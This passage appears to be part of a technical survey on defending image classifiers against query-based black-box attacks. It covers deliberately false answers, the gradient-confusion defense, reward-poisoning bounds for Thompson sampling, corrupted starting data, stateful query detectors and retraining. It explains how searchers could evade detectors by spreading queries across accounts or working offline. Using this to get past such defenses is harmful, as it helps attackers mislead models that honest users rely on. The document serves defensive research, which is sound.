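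Hiding a model's confidence scores also deprives honest users of useful information, since a doctor or a fraud analyst may need to know how confident the model is. It makes no difference to a searcher who uses the Beta version of Thompson sampling, which counts only successes and failures.

### False answers and Beta counts

To corrupt those counts, the defender has to return some wrong labels. Suppose a fraction f of the answers, chosen at random, turn an apparent success into a failure or the reverse. An arm with success rate μ then appears to have the rate

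$$\mu'=(1-f)\mu+f(1-\mu)=f+(1-2f)\mu,$$

so the gap between any two arms shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f. Take two arms with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and 100 pulls of each. With honest answers, the typical posteriors are Beta(61, 41) and Beta(41, 61). If 20 percent of the answers are false, they are Beta(57, 45) and Beta(45, 57).

| False answers | Apparent success rates | Posterior chance that the worse arm is better | Queries needed to tell the arms apart, relative to honest answers |
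|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.58 and 0.42 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.56 and 0.44 | 5% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.54 and 0.46 | 13% | 6.3 |

Giving false answers at random, with probability f, slows the searcher down, but the better arm still looks better as long as f is below one half. False answers also make each reported success less trustworthy. If an arm works 5 percent of the time and f is 20 percent, only about 17 percent of its reported successes are real.

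Adding enough randomness to make one answer in five wrong is unreasonable for most services, because honest users would get wrong answers just as often. Published defenses therefore add much less randomness, mostly to disturb the scores.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that a searcher can average out random noise by making more queries. Their deterministic defense keeps the winning label but changes the rest of the output so that the scores lead the searcher in a bad direction.

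Let f(x) be the probability of the top label minus that of the runner-up, which a searcher tries to reduce. The model's true output is ŷ, the user receives ỹ, and f̃ is the same difference calculated from ỹ. The defense looks for the output that solves

$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \langle\nabla f(x),\nabla\tilde f(x)\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\hat y-\tilde y\rVert_1\le\xi.$$

The inner product is small or negative when the direction that seems to reduce the difference is a poor guide to the direction that does. The constraint limits the total change to the scores, and the experiments use ξ = 0.5. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so the method approximates the gradients using the model's own derivatives. If the winning label changes, a final step restores it.

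One of the paper's theorems covers searches that try a random step and keep it if the scores improve. For very small steps, the searcher misjudges a step with probability θ/180, where θ is the angle in degrees between the true and apparent gradients. Over 100 steps on ten images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, which implies that the searcher misjudges about 15 percent of steps. Repeating a query doesn't help the searcher, because the answer is the same each time.

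The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which three searches caused an error within 1,000 queries. The gradient search is the bandit method of Ilyas and colleagues, and the Bayesian search, BruSLeAttack, uses the results of past pixel changes to choose new ones.

| Defense | Accuracy lost (%) | Square Attack | Gradient search | Bayesian search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.4 | 98.0 | 79.8 |
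| Random noise on the input | 1.0 | 80.5 | 41.5 | 82.9 |
| Random noise on the output | 0.6 | 64.1 | 47.7 | 68.6 |
| Random rescaling of the output | 0 | 47.3 | 25.1 | 51.8 |
| AAA, which also reshapes the scores | 0.1 | 43.4 | 38.1 | 66.8 |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 30.7 | 28.1 | 38.6 |

Gradient confusion did best against two of the three attacks and did not reduce accuracy, though it adds about 15 percent to the time per answer. The accuracy result slightly understates the harm, because the method keeps the winning label by design but distorts the scores. On ImageNet, a larger image collection, the absolute changes to the scores added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other defenses. A total change of that size could lower a reported confidence of 0.90 to 0.61.

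There is weaker evidence that gradient confusion works against searchers who know about it. Javeri and colleagues tried two adapted versions of Square Attack on a transformer model, and the better one succeeded on 30.1 percent of images. The corresponding figures were 36.2 percent for random rescaling and 40.5 percent for AAA. But the adapted versions look like a weak test, because the ordinary Square Attack, with a cap on the change to each pixel, had succeeded on 33.8 percent against gradient confusion on the same model.

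If a defender alters the model's confidence scores but leaves its labels unchanged, the effect on Thompson sampling depends on the reward. A Gaussian version that uses the fall in confidence as its reward would learn from misleading scores. A Beta version that counts errors would be unaffected, because it uses only the labels.

### How much corruption misleads Thompson sampling

Random errors are an inefficient way to mislead a bandit algorithm. Theorists have studied a much stronger opponent, who sees which arm the learner pulled and the reward it earned, then decides what reward the learner observes. The opponent's budget C is the total amount by which it changes the rewards.

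In the earlier example, where the arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, an opponent could turn two thirds of the better arm's successes into failures. That arm would then appear to succeed 20 percent of the time, so Thompson sampling would settle on the other. At the Lai–Robbins rate, it would pull the better arm about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The opponent would have to change only about 40 results, or 0.4 percent of the total, to make the learner lose nearly 2,000 successes.

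The attack needs only a small budget because a learner with low regret soon stops pulling arms that look bad, which leaves few results to falsify. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) proves that a budget of order ln T is enough to control any algorithm whose regret is of order ln T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduces this to order √(ln T) for UCB and shows that attacking epsilon-greedy with a shrinking ε still requires order ln T. More generally, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, state that a budget about as large as an algorithm's normal regret can make its regret linear.

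Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, protect the learner by assuming the worst about every arm's past results. If the opponent can remove at most C̄ in total, an arm's true rewards can't add up to more than the observed sum plus C̄. After k pulls of an arm, the learner therefore draws from

$$N\left(\hat\mu+\frac{\bar C}{k+1},\ \frac{1}{k+1}\right),$$

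where μ̂ is the observed sum divided by k + 1. With C̄ = 0 this is the ordinary Gaussian version.

The bonus keeps the algorithm trying a good arm after false failures, but it also makes the algorithm pull bad arms more often. An arm with gap Δ needs about C̄/Δ pulls before its bonus drops below the gap. Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so each bad arm adds about C̄ in total, whatever its gap. With K arms, Xu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(KT ln K) + KC̄, provided C̄ is at least the true budget. Wang, Zuo and colleagues show that an opponent with budget C can force regret of order KC on any algorithm, so the second term is unavoidable.

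If the learner doesn't know the budget, it can set C̄ to √(T ln K/K), which is about 40 for five arms and 5,000 rounds. Corruption up to that level doesn't change the order of the regret bound, but the guarantee fails above it. For linear models, the robust version gives less weight to results in directions where the posterior is still wide, since a false reward there would move the estimate most.

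The proof contains a constant of about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, so the bound is too loose to be useful at any realistic horizon. In simulations with five arms, 5,000 rounds and a budget of 25, ordinary Thompson sampling and UCB rarely chose the best arm, while the robust versions usually found it after some early exploration.

A searcher with few queries can't easily use this protection. With 64 arms, a gap of 0.1 and C̄ = 25, the bonus alone would take nearly 16,000 pulls to wear off, while the rotation search had about 2,000 queries in its one-try test.

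### Corrupted starting data

Some searches start from records of what worked before, and false records can do lasting damage. Invented failures have the same effect as a prior that is too pessimistic about a good arm. Adding 20 of them to a uniform prior gives Beta(1, 21), and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 about once in two million rounds. If the learner knows another arm that succeeds half the time, it will almost certainly never try the better arm with the false record.

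Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, published in October 2026, ask how many false records would guarantee full control. Their opponent can add records only before the learner starts, and each must contain a reward that could really occur. For Thompson sampling with Gaussian draws, they prove that a number of order

$$T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$$

is enough to make the learner choose one arm in every later round with high probability, even if that arm's true mean is close to the lowest possible reward. The number has to grow with T because genuine results gradually outweigh the false ones.

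In theory, the share of false records shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, but it shrinks slowly. With ten arms, rewards between 0 and 1, and a 90 percent guarantee, the main term of the formula gives about 160,000 false records for a million rounds and about 1,350 for 1,000 rounds, more than the number of rounds. The example with 20 invented failures needs far fewer because it only has to make one arm look worse than a decent alternative.

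Zeng and colleagues assume that the learner treats all its old data as reliable, and suggest that filtering or discounting the data could help. Their advice also matters to model owners, who could be misled in the same way if they test a model using shared records of past errors.

### What a real defender doesn't know

A defender would find it hard to use these theorems to mislead a searcher. The opponent in the theorems knows which arm the learner pulled, but a defender sees only an altered image or email and may not know what kind of alteration produced it. The searcher also decides what counts as a reward. For the result on starting data, the opponent must also know the learner's algorithm, its horizon and its genuine records.

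Wang, Zuo and colleagues compare their opponent, who knows which arm the learner has picked, with one who must choose the false rewards beforehand. The second opponent needs a much larger budget, of order T, to make regret linear, because it must falsify the best arm's reward in every round, whether or not the learner pulls that arm.

A defender also has to distinguish the searcher's queries from everyone else's. If the searcher sends 1 percent of the traffic and the defender can't tell which queries those are, changing 40 of the searcher's answers means changing about 4,000 in all. The theorems count only the changes to the learner's rewards, not the harm of misleading honest users. To hide a success selectively, the defender also has to know that the model's answer is wrong, and then it could return the right one instead.

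A search can succeed even if its regret grows linearly. In the example with 40 false results, the learner still succeeds on about 40 percent of its pulls, which is more than enough for a searcher who needs only one error.

### Detecting related queries

Looking for similar queries can help a defender detect an attack, because an attacker searching for errors often sends many near-copies of one input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes stateful defenses, which store past queries and compare each new one with them. If the similarity passes a threshold, the defense rejects the query or bans the account.

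Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the idea of detecting attacks by comparing each query with the same user's earlier ones. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. The detector averages the distance from a new query to the 50 most similar ones in the user's history and raises an alarm if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger an alarm on 0.1 percent of queries.

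One study counted the accounts a searcher would need if each alarm led to a ban. Two standard label-only searches triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 alarms before they succeeded. Dividing each search's average number of queries by its average number of alarms gives about 51 queries per alarm for both. The detector can hardly react faster, because it clears the history after each alarm and then needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. If opening an account costs a dollar, the search with fewer alarms costs about $288 per adversarial example.

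At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per query, an honest user who sends 1,000 unrelated images has about a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm, so an automatic ban would be harsh. Honest queries can also resemble one another, as successive frames from a security camera do. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) makes the same objection to comparing queries one pair at a time.

Lee and colleagues add a second test to distinguish a searcher's queries from others that may look alike, such as camera frames. A searcher, unlike a camera, uses earlier answers to choose the next query, so the model's scores tend to be correlated over time. The detector first collects at least 15 similar queries and then tests their scores for this correlation.

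A new detector was tested on 100 sequences of attack queries and 300 harmless sequences for each of two image collections. The harmless sequences included camera frames and noisy copies of one image. The detector flagged every attack and no harmless sequence. With its default settings, an earlier detector from *Blacklight* (2020) also flagged every attack, but it mistakenly flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences in each collection. In a mixed stream of queries, the new detector needed about 20 queries on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

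A detector that checks each account separately has fewer queries to compare when a searcher spreads them across several accounts. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing queries across all accounts, but this makes accidental matches more likely. Several published detectors have failed under adaptive testing, so good results against standard searches don't show that a detector will withstand adaptive ones.

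Detection also takes time. The rotation search usually caused an error within ten tries, before either the 50-query or the 15-query detector could have reacted. Detectors also miss any work that the searcher does offline on a surrogate model.

### Updating the model

Unlike the other measures, retraining the model on the errors found so far can remove those errors. It also leaves a searcher with confident beliefs about the old model, and a searcher who gives old results full weight may take a long time to adjust.

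A searcher who discounts old results will switch much sooner, and one who starts afresh on each input has no outdated counts. The update also has to change which alterations work best. If it halves every success rate, the searcher still has the correct ranking and only needs about twice as many queries per error.
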